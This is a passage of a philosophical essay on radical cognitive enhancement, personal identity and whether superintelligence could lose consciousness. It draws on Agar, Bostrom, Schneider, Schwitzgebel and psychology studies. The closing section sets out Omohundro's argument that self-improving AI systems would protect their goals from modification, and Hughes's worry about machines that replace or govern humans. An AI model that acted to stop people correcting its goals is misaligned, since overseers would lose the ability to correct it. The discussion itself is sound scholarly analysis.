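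Agar illustrates this with the film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, in which aliens turn humans into "pod people", who keep their memories but lose love and ambition, and are glad to have lost them. As Ben Davies explains in *Enhancement and the Conservative Bias*, Agar thinks it would be a mistake for a human to become a pod person, even one who knew they would be glad afterwards, though he does not think that being a pod person is objectively bad. The review of *Truly Human Enhancement* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that Romans felt much the same about Christianity, and southern segregationists about civil rights. This shows that people can be wrong to cling to their values, but not that they always are. The film is also an unfair picture of Bostrom's posthumans, who love their families more warmly than before.

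Agar's 2014 book, *Truly Human Enhancement*, explains more fully what greater ability might take away. He borrows the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre's distinction between external and internal goods, which Philosophical Disquisitions (2014) explains through chess. Prize money is an external good because it is only a result of playing well, while thinking carefully about an endgame is an internal good because it is part of playing. Under what Agar calls the objective ideal, an enhancement's value depends on how much it improves performance. Under his anthropocentric ideal, its value also depends on which internal goods it would leave people. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, had 700,000 games in memory and could evaluate 200 million positions a second. A chip with the same powers would win its owner many prizes, but the owner would miss what Kasparov experienced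 as he developed his talent over the years.

Agar thinks spectators would lose something too, because people can imagine themselves giving an exceptional human performance but not one far beyond human range, such as a fifteen-minute marathon. The reviewer and Bostrom reply that brilliant people would find harder problems to enjoy. Such people probably would, but they would be swapping one set of internal goods for another, and Agar is concerned with the goods people enjoy now.

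### A marriage and a novel

Agar describes two ways greater intelligence could damage a marriage. If only the wife takes the treatment, the interests she shared with her husband come to seem too simple to her, and she relates to him somewhat as an adult relates to a child, with affection but not as an equal. If both take it, they remain equals, but Agar expects their interests to diverge. Even if each could later find a partner who suited them better, he thinks they have strong reason to refuse the treatment now.

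Agar's prediction that the enhanced couple would diverge is weak because, as Davies points out, Agar gives no reason to expect it. A couple who love music might outgrow Bach but would probably still love music. Davies thinks even the unequal couple could share food, travel, sex and sport, because clever people can enjoy simple activities as long as they have other things to do. But he does not think this removes the worry, because the gap between them would be wider than any that couples have faced.

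He also explains why the promise of a better match should not reassure them. Someone who dropped a friend when offered a more amusing one would not have understood friendship. The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that people have reason to keep a valuable thing even when destroying it would make room for something better. A sculptor, for example, has reason not to break up a beautiful statue to make a finer one. Cohen thought, as Davies does, that a large enough benefit could outweigh this reason.

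Davies thinks Agar's argument works better without any reference to species. A young radical may dread becoming a ruthless capitalist like her father, and she has the same kind of reason to resist the change, even though ruthless capitalists are human. The argument then depends on how important a value is to the person who holds it. This makes it more secure, because it no longer depends on where the human species ends, but less general, because somebody who has few attachments, or who dislikes the person they are, may have little to protect.

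Agar writes in *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles* (2014) that we care about Jane Austen's fiction because of what we learn from it about human beings. Bostrom answers worries of this kind by saying that people who have learnt to appreciate Schoenberg may still delight in folk songs. In *Emma*, the heroine fails to notice a secret engagement, and many first-time readers miss it too. A vastly more intelligent reader might guess it at once, but that would be no great loss, since people who know the plot often enjoy the book more. It would be worse if she stopped recognising herself in it. Emma's vanity embarrasses readers who share it. Someone incapable of Emma's mistakes might admire the novel as adults admire a well-made picture book, without feeling that it had anything to do with her. Whether this would happen depends on what the treatment altered, because faster reasoning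 does not remove vanity, and very clever people can be vain too.

### Who gets to judge

Good parents do not let an eight-year-old marry or join the army, however persuasively the child argues, because the future adult will be better informed and may regret it. The same reasoning might entitle the Austen reader's future posthuman self to overrule her, but Agar argues that the adult's authority depends on most children wanting to grow up. They love their toys, but they are also excited about doing what their parents do. An adult who expects radical enhancement should likewise choose with the later self's judgement in mind, while one who does not expect it can ignore an imagined superior being who considers her marriage worthless.

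This protects people who have already decided against enhancement, but it does not help someone who is still deciding, because her decision determines whether the later judge has authority over her. She has to go by the values she has now. Agar thinks his values make it wrong for him to become a posthuman, just as they make it wrong for him to become a chimpanzee, although he considers neither creature objectively inferior.

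Agar argued that posthumans' superior intellects give us no reason to adopt their values, just as dogs' superior sense of smell gives us no reason to adopt theirs. In his half of the letters by Hughes and Bostrom, Bostrom concedes that a posthuman judge might be corrupt, mistaken or interested in other things. But he claims that our own values, if we examine them carefully, include some that only posthumans could fully realise. His clearest example is health. People still want to avoid cancer after they reach seventy, and if nobody died of disease while other causes of death stayed the same, life expectancy would rise to about a thousand years.

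Agar concedes in his letter that his argument from identity gives no reason to reject radical life extension. His objection in *Humanity's End* was a separate one. He predicted that people who no longer aged would have so many years to lose that they would avoid even driving to the cinema. Davies replies that people rarely weigh small risks so exactly, and a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews remarks that many young people already risk long futures for excitement. Davies adds that people might judge such risks more accurately if they also became more intelligent.

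Agar and Bostrom disagree more deeply about intelligence, where Lewis's phrase "perfectly acquainted" causes trouble. To be perfectly acquainted with music that only posthumans can follow, the Austen reader would have to hear it as they do. By then she might share their desires, including their desires about what to desire. Her idealised self would then be the kind of judge whose authority Agar denies. This does not refute the theory, since people sensibly care what they would think if they knew more. But they have most reason to trust a better-informed self who still cares about what they care about now. Bostrom's conditions about keeping desires and relationships therefore matter to the value of the change as well as to survival.

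### The child who grows up

Bostrom's favourite comparison for enhancement is growing up. Adults have far greater cognitive capacities than infants, though they have lost some abilities, such as learning a language without an accent. Any standard that rules out enhancement for changing people too much would also rule out growing up. He argues that if humans normally matured into posthumans, everyone would regard a failure to do so as a misfortune.

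Agar finds growing up a little tragic but still worthwhile. Davies reports that Agar would advise against a "Peter Pan" pill that kept someone a child forever, because childhood leads to a long period of fairly stable interests, in which people can make lasting plans. Adults change too, but the interests they give up do not usually become meaningless to them, the way toys can when a child grows up. Agar fears that radical enhancement would end this stability. If becoming more intelligent is good for a person, becoming even more intelligent would be good too, and there may be no point at which to stop.

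Davies compares this to a beach that gets slightly better the further one walks. Someone who always walks on to the next stretch will never sit down, but most people could pick a spot and stay there, knowing that the choice was somewhat arbitrary. Agar thinks a life that settles at what we now call adulthood is more valuable than one that settles at some arbitrary later stage. Davies disagrees, because if stability is what matters, it need not come at the present human level.

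The comparison with growing up defeats a blanket objection to large mental changes, but adults usually have more to lose than children, who break no promises when they grow bored with toy trains. Still, most children's strongest attachment is to their parents, and it commonly survives the child becoming more intelligent than the parents, even if it changes a good deal. So a large shift in ability need not end a loving relationship, although no child has outgrown its parents by as much as Agar has in mind.

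### The reversal test

Agar might simply be attached to the way things are, a prejudice known as status quo bias. In 2006, Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord proposed the reversal test to detect it. The test is to ask someone who believes that increasing a quantity such as intelligence would be bad whether decreasing it would be good. If they think that would be bad too, they must believe that the present level is at or near the best one, and they need to explain why. Evolution did not set human intelligence at the level that would make people's lives go best, so it would be a coincidence if the present level were that good.

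They added a double reversal test. In it, a poison in the water supply is about to lower everyone's intelligence slightly, and doctors offset it with a permanent gene therapy. Years later the poison disappears, and the therapy will now make people cleverer than they were at the start unless someone intervenes. Few would want to damage their brains to prevent this. If it would be wrong to prevent the gain, it is hard to see why it would have been wrong to seek it directly.

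Agar can pass the first test more easily than a critic who opposes all enhancement. He favours moderate increases, so he does not think the present level is ideal. He can also explain that the best level for existing people is fairly close to it because their loves and projects developed around human abilities. If everyone had always been far more intelligent, they would have developed different projects, and his reasoning would apply to those projects instead. He accepts that children born into a posthuman society would have no reason to regret it.

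The double reversal test is a harder problem for people who oppose a small gain in intelligence than for those who oppose a large one, and the Austen reader is considering a large one. Agar openly prefers what exists, so the question is whether that preference is reasonable. It clearly is in a marriage, since nobody accuses a husband of status quo bias for not looking for a better wife. It seems less reasonable when applied to understanding itself, because a physicist who wants to know how gravity works has no loyalty to the amount that humans can currently grasp.

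### Moderate steps

Brennan accepts much of Agar's case but argues that people could still reach radical enhancement over generations. He imagines a society whose members all undergo moderate enhancement and keep their values, identities and moral standing. Once their improved abilities become normal, later generations take further moderate steps, until they have abilities that would be radical enhancements for an unenhanced person. In his view, Agar has shown only that people should avoid radically enhancing *effects*, meaning changes that are radical for the individual who undergoes them.

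A baby born late in this process would still need an enormous boost to reach the new norm. Brennan therefore adds three restrictions. New enhancements must be moderate compared with the person's own baseline, doctors must measure that baseline at age two or later, and some enhancements must come before birth or in the early years. Each person would then grow up with most of their abilities already in place, and nobody would have to abandon an established adult life.

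The scheme avoids the losses Agar describes because no adult goes through the whole change. For the same reason, it offers the Austen reader very little. She could have a moderate enhancement, but only her distant descendants could be posthuman. Brennan acknowledges that this will disappoint most transhumanists.

Agar also thinks it matters less than his critics do whether the change is gradual. In his letter, he points out that dementia is no more desirable when it comes on slowly. Davies gives the example of a young couple, deeply in love, who go into politics and drift by small stages into a marriage kept up for the voters. They end up content, and look back on their early love as naive. If they had foreseen this, they would have had strong reason to prevent it. One advantage of slow change is that partners can influence how each other develops. The generational version may avoid even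 the couple's loss, because each generation would start with its own attachments. But parents would have to accept children who were somewhat further from them, and Agar sees nothing wrong in preferring children who will not regard their parents as primitive.

### Goods that nobody can picture

Bostrom concedes that our ability to imagine posthuman life soon "trails off". The philosopher Andrés Vaccari, in *Why Should We Become Posthuman?*, argues that this defeats Bostrom's case. Someone who has never been kite-surfing can still decide to try it for reasons they understand: it looks fun, it is safe enough, and they like flying. Bostrom likewise asks people to endorse posthumanity for reasons, which requires them to see posthuman lives as continuous with their own values and to suppose that other people share those values. But human minds cannot grasp the goods that are supposed to make posthuman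 life so much better. Since unknown things cannot be reasons, Vaccari concludes that posthumanity should carry no weight in moral debates about enhancement. He finds four accounts of value in Bostrom's writings and rejects each as a foundation for the argument.

The objection is strongest against entirely new emotions and art forms. Bostrom can reply that children reasonably look forward to adult life without understanding romantic love, but adults who were once children can tell them that love is worth having. The valley dwellers had similar testimony from the sage, who had seen the plains, but nobody can yet give it to the Austen reader.

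The argument is much less persuasive against goods that people already understand and merely want more of. A thousand years without cancer is hard to imagine in detail, but the reason for wanting to avoid cancer stays the same throughout. A mathematician who has spent her life on a problem knows why she would like to understand its solution, even if it is beyond her. So Vaccari seems wrong to deny posthuman goods any weight. He has a better case against the claim that unimaginable goods make the choice obvious, especially when the Austen reader would be giving up things whose value she knows very well.

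### The charge of dehumanisation

Kass and Fukuyama fear something worse than a bad trade-off. Kass, a physician and bioethicist, argued that turning a man into a cockroach would dehumanise him, and that trying to turn him into more than a man might do so too. He thought people owe particular respect to the nature they have been given. He also feared a society like the one in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, whose inhabitants are comfortable but have no deep loves or longings. They are close to automatons in the second sense, since they feel pleasure but hardly direct their own lives.

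Fukuyama, a political scientist, argued in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002) that equal human dignity rests on an essential quality he called Factor X. He thought it came from the way features such as reason, emotion and moral choice combine in human beings, not from any one of them alone. Altering that combination might destroy the basis for treating people as equals, and enhanced people might demand superior rights.

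Bostrom replied to both in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity*. He argues that nature's gifts include cancer, malaria and dementia, which people are right to refuse. Blackford adds the philosopher Allen Buchanan's related argument that because we can judge some parts of human nature good and others bad, we must have some standard besides human nature itself. Bostrom reads *Brave New World* as a warning against something close to the opposite of enhancement, because its rulers deliberately stunt their subjects' minds. He also distinguishes dignity as the moral status that entitles someone to basic respect from dignity as a kind of excellence or nobility, which people have in different degrees. He thinks posthumans could have both, and that recognising their moral status need not reduce anyone else's, just as men kept theirs when societies recognised women's.

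This is a good answer to Kass's appeal to nature. Some increases in ability might still not be good for the person who received them, but Agar's argument from attachment explains why better than the cockroach does. Fukuyama's fear about equality is harder to dismiss, and Agar shares it. He thinks that radical cognitive enhancement would probably produce "post-persons", whose moral status would exceed that of persons. On his view, a rescuer who could save either a person or a post-person from a burning building, but not both, would have to save the post-person. Post-persons might even sacrifice humans for important ends, as humans now sacrifice animals in medical research. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews replies that beings with greater moral insight might agree with the philosopher Peter Singer that humans treat animals badly, and would then treat humans better than humans treat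 animals. That is possible, but a wife who cares about her husband might not want his safety to depend on it.

### Hughes on where the argument belongs

The sociologist James Hughes was one of four transhumanists Agar criticised in *Humanity's End*. After fifteen years of disagreeing with him, Hughes concluded in *Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans* (2026) that Agar had described a real danger but attributed it to the wrong beings. Hughes still thinks the argument fails when humans are enhanced gradually and democratically. A woman who receives a neural prosthesis for dementia, and later a gene therapy that slows her ageing, is still somebody's daughter, and she still votes, pays taxes and grieves. Enhanced humans arrive one at a time, through medical systems that democracies can regulate, whereas he expects superintelligent machines to arrive all at once, with minds that even their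 makers do not understand.

Hughes therefore accepts Agar's conclusion in the case of machines. He argues that humans have no obligation to create beings that would replace or govern them, and that a power they could not understand would rule them even if it were benevolent. He does not permanently exclude conscious machines from moral concern, and proposes a "conservative immigration policy" under which democratic states would examine the machines' values and behaviour and extend their legal standing as they earned trust. Full membership would be for beings willing to live with humans in rough equality, under moral codes that both sides can understand.

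His examples of human enhancement are mild, however. Agar favours preventing dementia and would not object to the woman's prosthesis. The Austen reader's treatment would change her far more. She would still be somebody's daughter, but her neighbours might find her reasoning as hard to understand as a machine's, and she might no longer live with them as even a rough equal. By Hughes's test, they might then have grounds for caution about her too. Hughes had noticed a similar difficulty in his and Bostrom's 2007 letters, where he asked whether posthumans should be free to remove all their fellow-feeling for ordinary humans. He thought that the need to preserve a capacity for solidarity would have to limit what people could choose to become.

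## A mind so expert that it no longer needs consciousness

Agar and Bostrom both assume that the Austen reader would still feel things after her treatment. Schneider argues that great intelligence could itself end feeling. If she is right, the treatment might turn the reader into an automaton in the first sense, one without experience, even if her brain remained entirely biological.

### The efficiency argument

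Schneider makes the argument in Nautilus' *It May Not Feel Like Anything To Be an Alien* (2020), an essay that first appeared in 2016. Her subject is superintelligent AI, on Earth or elsewhere in the universe. Spelled out, the reasoning runs as follows:

1. Only a small part of what a human mind does is conscious.
2. Consciousness tends to accompany new tasks that need attention and slow, deliberate thought.
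3. Practice makes a task automatic, so that people can do it without conscious attention.
4. A superintelligence would have expert knowledge of every field and would compute very fast over vast databases, so hardly anything would be new to it.
5. It could therefore do nearly everything by nonconscious processing.
6. A system that keeps improving itself has reason to drop whatever it does not need, so it might eliminate consciousness for the sake of efficiency.

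Her example is an experienced driver on a familiar road. A learner has to think about the mirror, the pedals and the car in front. Ten years later the same person can drive home while planning dinner and hardly remember the junctions. Schneider's superintelligence would do everything this way. She finds the conclusion depressing, and suggests that consciousness may prove to be a brief episode in the history of the cosmos. Peter Watts's novel *Blindsight* (2006) is the best-known fictional version of the idea. Its human crew meets aliens that are far more capable but have no inner life, and Watts lets the reader suspect that consciousness uses a lot of resources and that most intelligent life in the universe does without it.

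The driver is a less helpful example than it first appears. The driver no longer has to think consciously about driving, and so thinks about dinner instead. People usually welcome automatic skills because they free attention for something else. The example shows consciousness moving from one subject to another, and only step 4 gives any reason to think it could run out of subjects.

Step 6 also assumes that consciousness uses resources. Slow deliberation takes time, but nobody knows whether the feeling that goes with it uses anything more. If Chalmers is right that experience depends on a system's functional organisation, a superintelligence could not remove the experience and keep the organisation. It would have to switch to a more efficient organisation that happened to lack feeling. That could happen, but the argument gives no reason to expect the most efficient design to lack feeling.

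Schneider has other reasons for doubting that advanced machines would be conscious. She is unsure whether silicon can support consciousness, and she thinks AI companies might deliberately avoid building machines that feel, to avoid being accused of robot slavery. The second reason does not apply to enhanced people. A company selling upgrades would have a motive to preserve consciousness, since few customers would knowingly pay to stop feeling.

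### From a machine to a person

Schneider's term "postbiological" covers both AI and biological brains that became superintelligent through enhancement. In *The Future of the Mind* (2019), she also suggests that gradual replacement, like the 2025 buyer's, could turn a human brain into a complete AI. So the efficiency argument could apply to a human being, but only with several more premises.

One is that enhancement works the way practice does. Some enhancements might, such as a chip that gave its owner fluent Mandarin, replacing years of conscious effort with a skill that was automatic from the first day. But the buyer of 2025 pays for a larger working memory, which might let a person attend to more things at once. That sounds like more experience rather than less.

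The argument also assumes that a whole life consists of tasks a person could master, but people value much of their lives for what it is like and not for what it gets done. The Austen reader knows how *Emma* ends and still enjoys it every winter. A hot bath presents no new problem, yet familiarity has not removed the experience of it. Schneider's pattern fits driving to work much better than listening to a favourite song.

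The last premise is that the person would lose the capacity for consciousness rather than just use it less. A driver's full attention returns at once when a child runs into the road, so the driver still had that capacity while using it less. A superintelligence that rewrites its own code might delete a capacity it hardly ever used. But a person would have to choose to delete it, which seems unlikely, or lose it through a process that nobody chose.

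The unchosen process is easier to imagine. Suppose the Austen reader buys one upgrade a year, and each is a relief. The first handles her correspondence, the next her accounts, and a later one makes small talk with the neighbours. After forty years she might pay attention to very little of what she does, although she never decided to feel less. This resembles the gradual drift in values that threatens anyone who changes by moderate steps, except that people whose values drift can still be pleased or sorry about it, and she could be neither if she had stopped having experiences altogether.

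### What practice does to awareness

Research on skill gives step 3 a good deal of support. Vanderbilt University's *Study gives new meaning to ‘let your fingers do the walking’* (2013) reports that psychologists at Vanderbilt and Kobe universities tested 100 people on their typing. The typists averaged 72 words a minute, about six keystrokes a second, with 94 per cent accuracy. When given 80 seconds to fill in the letters on a picture of a blank keyboard, they put an average of only 15 in the right places. They could type letters whose positions they could not consciously recall.

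In a second experiment, the team had 24 skilled typists learn the Dvorak keyboard, which arranges the letters differently. Once reasonably proficient, they could place only 17 letters, even though they had learned the layout recently, so they had apparently never memorised it. This complicates the usual theory that learners start with conscious knowledge of each action, which fades as the skill becomes automatic. If people can acquire a new skill without conscious knowledge of its details, minds may need consciousness even less than Schneider supposes, but the link she draws between consciousness and novelty is also weaker than step 2 implies. However, the typists were presumably still conscious of the screen and the words they were copying.

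Charlton and Starkey, two psychologists at the University of Waikato in New Zealand, have tested something very close to Schneider's own example. For *Driving without awareness* (2011), they paid people to drive a simulated road regularly for 12 weeks. The drivers' speed and lane position soon became steadier, and they found the driving easier. For *Driving on familiar roads* (2013), Charlton and Starkey ran 20 sessions over three months and compared the regular drivers with a control group who met the same scenarios in a single session. The researchers sometimes removed buildings or changed the road signs from English to German.

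The Association for Psychological Science's *Navigating Familiar Roads May Lead to Driving on “Autopilot”* reports that by the fifth and sixth sessions, some of the 24 regular drivers said they were "zoning out" or driving without thinking about it. By the seventh, they were less likely to notice missing buildings or altered signs, but they had become better at spotting changes that mattered for steering, such as missing lane lines, and at detecting a particular type of vehicle. Practice had made them more selective rather than worse at seeing the road, and what they picked out no longer seemed to need their full attention, as Schneider's argument predicts for a commuter.

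Unlike a commuter, who only wants to get home, a golfer wants to win. Arsal, Eccles and Ericsson, in *Cognitive Mediation of Putting*, asked 52 students to say their thoughts aloud as they putted on an artificial green. Half were good golfers, with an average handicap of about 4, and half were weaker, with an average of about 23. The good golfers voiced more relevant thoughts per putt (5.97 against 4.08), though they should have voiced fewer if skill made putting automatic. They also voiced more when they putted from a new spot than when they repeated a putt (6.31 against 5.64), while the weaker golfers showed no significant difference.

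Earlier work by Beilock and Carr had suggested the opposite. In their experiments, novices recalled about two more steps in the mechanics of a putt than experts did. Arsal and colleagues object that these golfers had to describe the putt so that a friend could copy it, which is different from reporting what they were thinking. The golfers had also made at least 70 putts beforehand, whereas in a real game they couldn't practise the same putt first.

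Ericsson's explanation is that people let everyday tasks such as tying shoelaces become automatic because they only want to do them adequately, while experts resist automaticity so that they can monitor and improve what they do. The number of thoughts a golfer voices is a poor measure of how much the golfer feels, and good golfers may just have more vocabulary for the game. Still, the finding weakens the inference from mastery to automatic performance. Schneider's superintelligence never stops improving itself, which makes it more like the golfer than the driver. Neither group of golfers said much about the movement of the club, so some of their skill probably was automatic. The good golfers' extra thoughts were mostly about the distance, the path of the ball and the strength of the stroke. Expertise seems to have moved their attention to harder questions, and consciousness would become unnecessary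 only if they ran out of those questions too.

### Unconscious or merely unattended

Even a fully automatic task might involve some experience. The driver who cannot remember the junctions may never have been aware of them, or may have been aware of each one briefly and then forgotten it. Hyman, Sarb and Wise-Swanson (2014), in *Failure to see money on a tree*, tried to separate these possibilities. They clipped three dollar bills to a branch and bent it across a campus path at head height, so that everyone who passed had to move their head to avoid it. Only 70 of the 396 walkers stopped to look at the money or take it, but all but 12 avoided the branch. They conclude that people can use what they see to guide their movements without becoming aware of it, perhaps because the brain processes visual information for action and for recognition along different pathways.

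The result is striking, but the measure of awareness is crude. A student who noticed some paper on a twig and hurried on to a lecture would count as unaware. Someone can also be conscious of a branch in front of their face without recognising that the paper on it is money.

Psychologists call missing things in this way inattentional blindness. Researchers usually test for it by asking people afterwards whether they noticed anything unusual, and they take "no" to mean that the person saw nothing. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments, with 25,000 people, that checked this assumption. In the first, participants judged which arm of a cross was longer, and on the fourth trial a red line appeared off to one side. Afterwards, 28.6 per cent said they had noticed nothing unusual. When these people were told that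 there had been a line and asked which side it was on, 63.6 per cent were right, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. A group would get that score if about 27 per cent knew the answer and the rest guessed, or if most of them had a very faint impression.

The study also found that people were cautious about saying they had noticed something, and that even those who were confident they had seen nothing did better than chance. Nartker and colleagues think that inattention may degrade awareness instead of abolishing it. Their results do not prove this, because patients with blindsight, the condition that gave Watts his title, can also guess correctly about objects they say they cannot see, and most researchers take that as a sign of unconscious vision. But the results remove one of the main reasons for thinking that unattended perception involves no experience.

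Schneider's argument depends on the stronger view. If attention only makes experience stronger or weaker, a mind that did everything automatically would have faint experience instead of none, and would not strictly be an automaton. The Austen reader would still lose something serious, because she wants to enjoy the novel and not just be dimly aware of it. But the loss would come in degrees, and she might be able to notice it and turn back.

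### Endless novelty

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel finds Schneider too pessimistic. In *Is Most of the Intelligence in the Universe Non-Conscious AI?* (2016), he accepts that machines may come to outnumber biological minds, but gives two reasons to hope they would be conscious.

The first is that the universe will not run out of new problems. Mathematical problems can be arbitrarily hard, and some have no solution that a finite process could find. Schwitzgebel admits that a superintelligence might not care about mathematics, so he puts more weight on its dealings with other superintelligences. A mind that competes or cooperates with them gains by being slightly cleverer than they are, and they gain by catching up, so they would keep creating new problems for one another. He sees no upper limit to how difficult these problems could become.

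One reader of the post objected that the first superintelligence would have every reason to prevent rivals from arising and might need only a six-hour lead to do it. Schwitzgebel replied that controlling the Earth is much easier than controlling everything a superintelligence could reach. If parts of the superintelligence were far enough apart, they could not coordinate and might become competitors. His reply probably applies better to human enhancement, because many people would be enhancing themselves at once and each would have to deal with the others. Competition could also favour minds that had given up conscious experience, a danger that also arises with uploaded minds.

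The reply is effective against step 4, but it doesn't challenge step 2. It shares Schneider's assumption that new problems require consciousness. The evidence for that comes from human beings, who can concentrate on only a few things at a time. A mind that could examine a million possible moves at once might handle an unfamiliar rival as it handled everything else, without consciousness. Endless novelty would preserve conscious experience only if minds very unlike ours also needed it to deal with novelty, and nobody has shown that they would.

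### A mind that shares information with itself

Schwitzgebel's second reason, which does not depend on novelty, is that a large, complex mind has to coordinate its parts. If the part that sees does not share information with the part that plans, the whole system will not act coherently for long. Many scientific theories connect consciousness with this kind of sharing. On some, a mental state is conscious if its content is available to the rest of the mind. On others, the mind must also represent the state to itself.

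Suppose a large AI detects a lot of visible light from one direction. It registers that it has detected the light, can report this to other AIs, and adjusts its hearing, language and long-term plans accordingly. On theories of this sort, its representation of the light would be conscious, even if the AI had detected such light a billion times before.

The same point suggests that the driver is a poor model for a whole mind. The driver can steer without much awareness because steering is one skill among many, and the rest of the mind does not need the details. But something still has to decide whether to go home or to the shop, remember that a friend is coming to dinner, and change plans if the car breaks down. Those decisions draw on information from many sources. Making every skill automatic would not remove the need to coordinate them, and might well increase it.

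In reply, a reader who designs software architectures for AI agreed that an intelligent system would need to represent itself and share information widely, but said that the routines for doing so were much like those for memory or object recognition. Nothing about them seemed likely to produce feeling. Schwitzgebel answered that he meant sharing as a feature that suggests consciousness in systems that are already serious candidates because of their complexity and sophisticated behaviour, not as a sufficient condition for consciousness in every system.

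The philosopher Ned Block's distinction between access and phenomenal consciousness explains why the rejoinder is hard to dismiss. Information is access-conscious if a mind can use it freely in reasoning, speech and action, and a state is phenomenally conscious if it feels like something. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige (2026), in *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, point out that, given this distinction, it takes a further argument to show that globally available information is also felt. They are not persuaded that there are two kinds of consciousness that can occur separately, since no measurement could establish it. But that uncertainty does not help Schwitzgebel much, because if nobody can measure feeling separately from access, nobody can confirm that a mind with plenty of access also has feeling.

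Novelty gives a superintelligence something to think about, and coherence gives it an organisation that resembles the conscious part of a human mind. Coherence is the better reason for hope, especially for an enhanced human, who starts with a brain in which sharing and experience already go together. Only a particular kind of upgrade would separate them.

### The 2025 test of two theories

Whether such a separation is possible depends on what consciousness is, and two of the leading theories recently underwent an unusually demanding test. Global workspace theory holds that information becomes conscious when the brain amplifies it and broadcasts it widely, in a burst of activity that proponents call ignition. Schwitzgebel's second reply fits this theory well. Integrated information theory holds that consciousness is a network's power to influence itself as a unified whole. On this theory,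 a highly expert mind could have a great deal of consciousness or almost none, depending on how tightly its physical parts were connected. The novelty of its tasks and the usefulness of sharing information would not matter.

*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports a collaboration between supporters of both theories and researchers who favoured neither. Before the results came in, they agreed on what each theory predicted and what would count as failure. They showed 256 people pictures of faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds each. They recorded brain activity with scanners, magnetic sensors outside the head and, in 34 patients with epilepsy, electrodes inside the skull.

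Workspace theorists expected a burst in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, when a picture appeared and another when it vanished. Many of the 655 electrodes there picked up the first burst, but in the main analysis none picked up both. The team also found information in the prefrontal cortex about whether the participant was looking at a face or an object, but none about which face or object it was, although participants could plainly see that. Integrated information theorists expected activity at the back of the brain to last as long as the picture did, and some of it did. They also expected the visual areas there to stay synchronised throughout, but they didn't. Each theory therefore passed some tests and failed others that its own supporters had accepted as important.

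The experiment matters for the science of consciousness but has little bearing on Schneider's superintelligence. It tested the theories' predictions about where and when activity should occur in a human brain. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that it could not directly test the central idea of either theory. Supporters of the workspace theory can revise their claims about the prefrontal cortex while keeping the idea of a workspace, and a heavily enhanced mind might broadcast information without a prefrontal cortex. The participants also looked straight at each picture with full attention, so the study did not examine the practised, half-attentive state on which the efficiency argument depends.

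Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige argue that many theories make the same predictions about the same brain signals, so an experiment can count against several at once without showing which is right. Evidence against these two theories would therefore not establish a third. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) sets out plans to test the same two theories in monkeys and mice.

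### Asking the expert

Schwitzgebel has become more guarded since 2016. In his 2026 book draft, *AI and Consciousness*, he argues that we do not know whether AI systems are conscious, and that we will not know before we have made thousands or millions whose consciousness is disputable. Schwitzgebel and Pober (2024) argue that a system's origin should affect how far we trust its behaviour as evidence of consciousness. If an alien and a robot behave with equal sophistication, but engineers designed the robot to mimic human beings, it is reasonable to doubt the robot's consciousness more than the alien's. The engineers could have made the robot seem human without giving it any feelings.

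An enhanced person falls somewhere between the two. The Austen reader learned to talk about her feelings by having them, so at first her reports are as reliable as anyone's. But suppose one of her upgrades takes over conversation, and its designers have trained it to sound like her to satisfy her family. When that upgrade tells her husband how much she is enjoying *Emma*, it is saying what it was trained to say, as the robot does.

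She would have the best chance of finding out early on. The drivers in New Zealand noticed that something had changed without needing a theory of consciousness, and they mentioned it themselves after five or six sessions. Someone whose days were becoming automatic might notice too, as long as she was still the one answering the question, and could then decide to go back to writing her own letters.

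## A pill that changes what you want

The Austen reader can go back to writing her own letters only if she still wants to, and some modifications would change what a person wants. In the best-known example, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines someone offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi knows what the pill does and refuses it. *Preference stability*, on the forum LessWrong, explains his reasoning. If he took the pill, he would want to murder people, so he would do it and more people would die, which he thinks would be bad.

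Telling him that he would enjoy it wouldn't persuade him, because a contented murderer is what he wants to prevent. He only has to care about the people he would kill and see that they are safer if he stays as he is. He doesn't need any special attachment to his own character. Likewise, a paperclip maximiser, an imagined machine that always does whatever it expects to produce the most paperclips, would not rewrite itself to have other interests, because it would then make fewer paperclips.

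### Present values as the judge

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro generalised this reasoning in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), arguing that almost all self-improving systems would protect their utility functions from modification. A utility function gives every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. In a lecture on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he points out that changing one's own mind, unlike most actions, affects everything the agent does afterwards, so a better way of learning helps permanently and even a slightly altered goal does permanent damage. His example is an agent that loves books until a malicious arsonist gives it the goal of burning them. It would then work against everything it had cared about.

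The rule is that an agent should accept a change only if

*expected utility with the change > expected utility without it*,

where the agent's present values supply both figures. Suppose, for illustration, that Gandhi's values count each murder as −1 and that he expects the pill to make him commit fifty. The man he would become might count those murders as +50, but the rule counts them as −50, so he refuses.

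Goals can still change. If a billionaire promised to save a thousand lives in return for Gandhi taking the pill, a Gandhi who cared only about the number of deaths should take it. He would have a reason to refuse only if he also cared about not being a killer himself.

Omohundro himself describes three exceptions. An agent with the odd goal of making its own stored utility function read zero would have to change the function to succeed. An agent short of storage might delete parts of its goals that it never expected to use. In the third exception, which he credits to Carl Shulman, a peaceful agent could make itself safer by adding a desire for revenge and letting its enemies know, because an agent that openly wants revenge, even when revenge would harm it, is a risky target.

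Some philosophers deny that reason requires agents to protect their goals. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that an agent which drops a goal has not neglected any means that reason required it to take. *How it could not be instrumental to preserve any goal*, a plainer statement of the argument, grants that keeping a goal usually makes success more likely, but holds that instrumental reason only governs how agents pursue the goals they have. Once they abandon a goal, it is no longer theirs, so there is no moment at which abandoning it was irrational.

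That may be right about someone who stops caring about something, as people do about stamp collecting. Gandhi's case is different because he has to act before his values change. When he takes the pill, he still wants people to live and knows that taking it will get them killed. Omohundro's prediction also holds up fairly well against the objection. If keeping a goal usually helps to achieve it, agents that do what helps will mostly keep their goals, whether or not reason requires it.

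### A million dollars a pill

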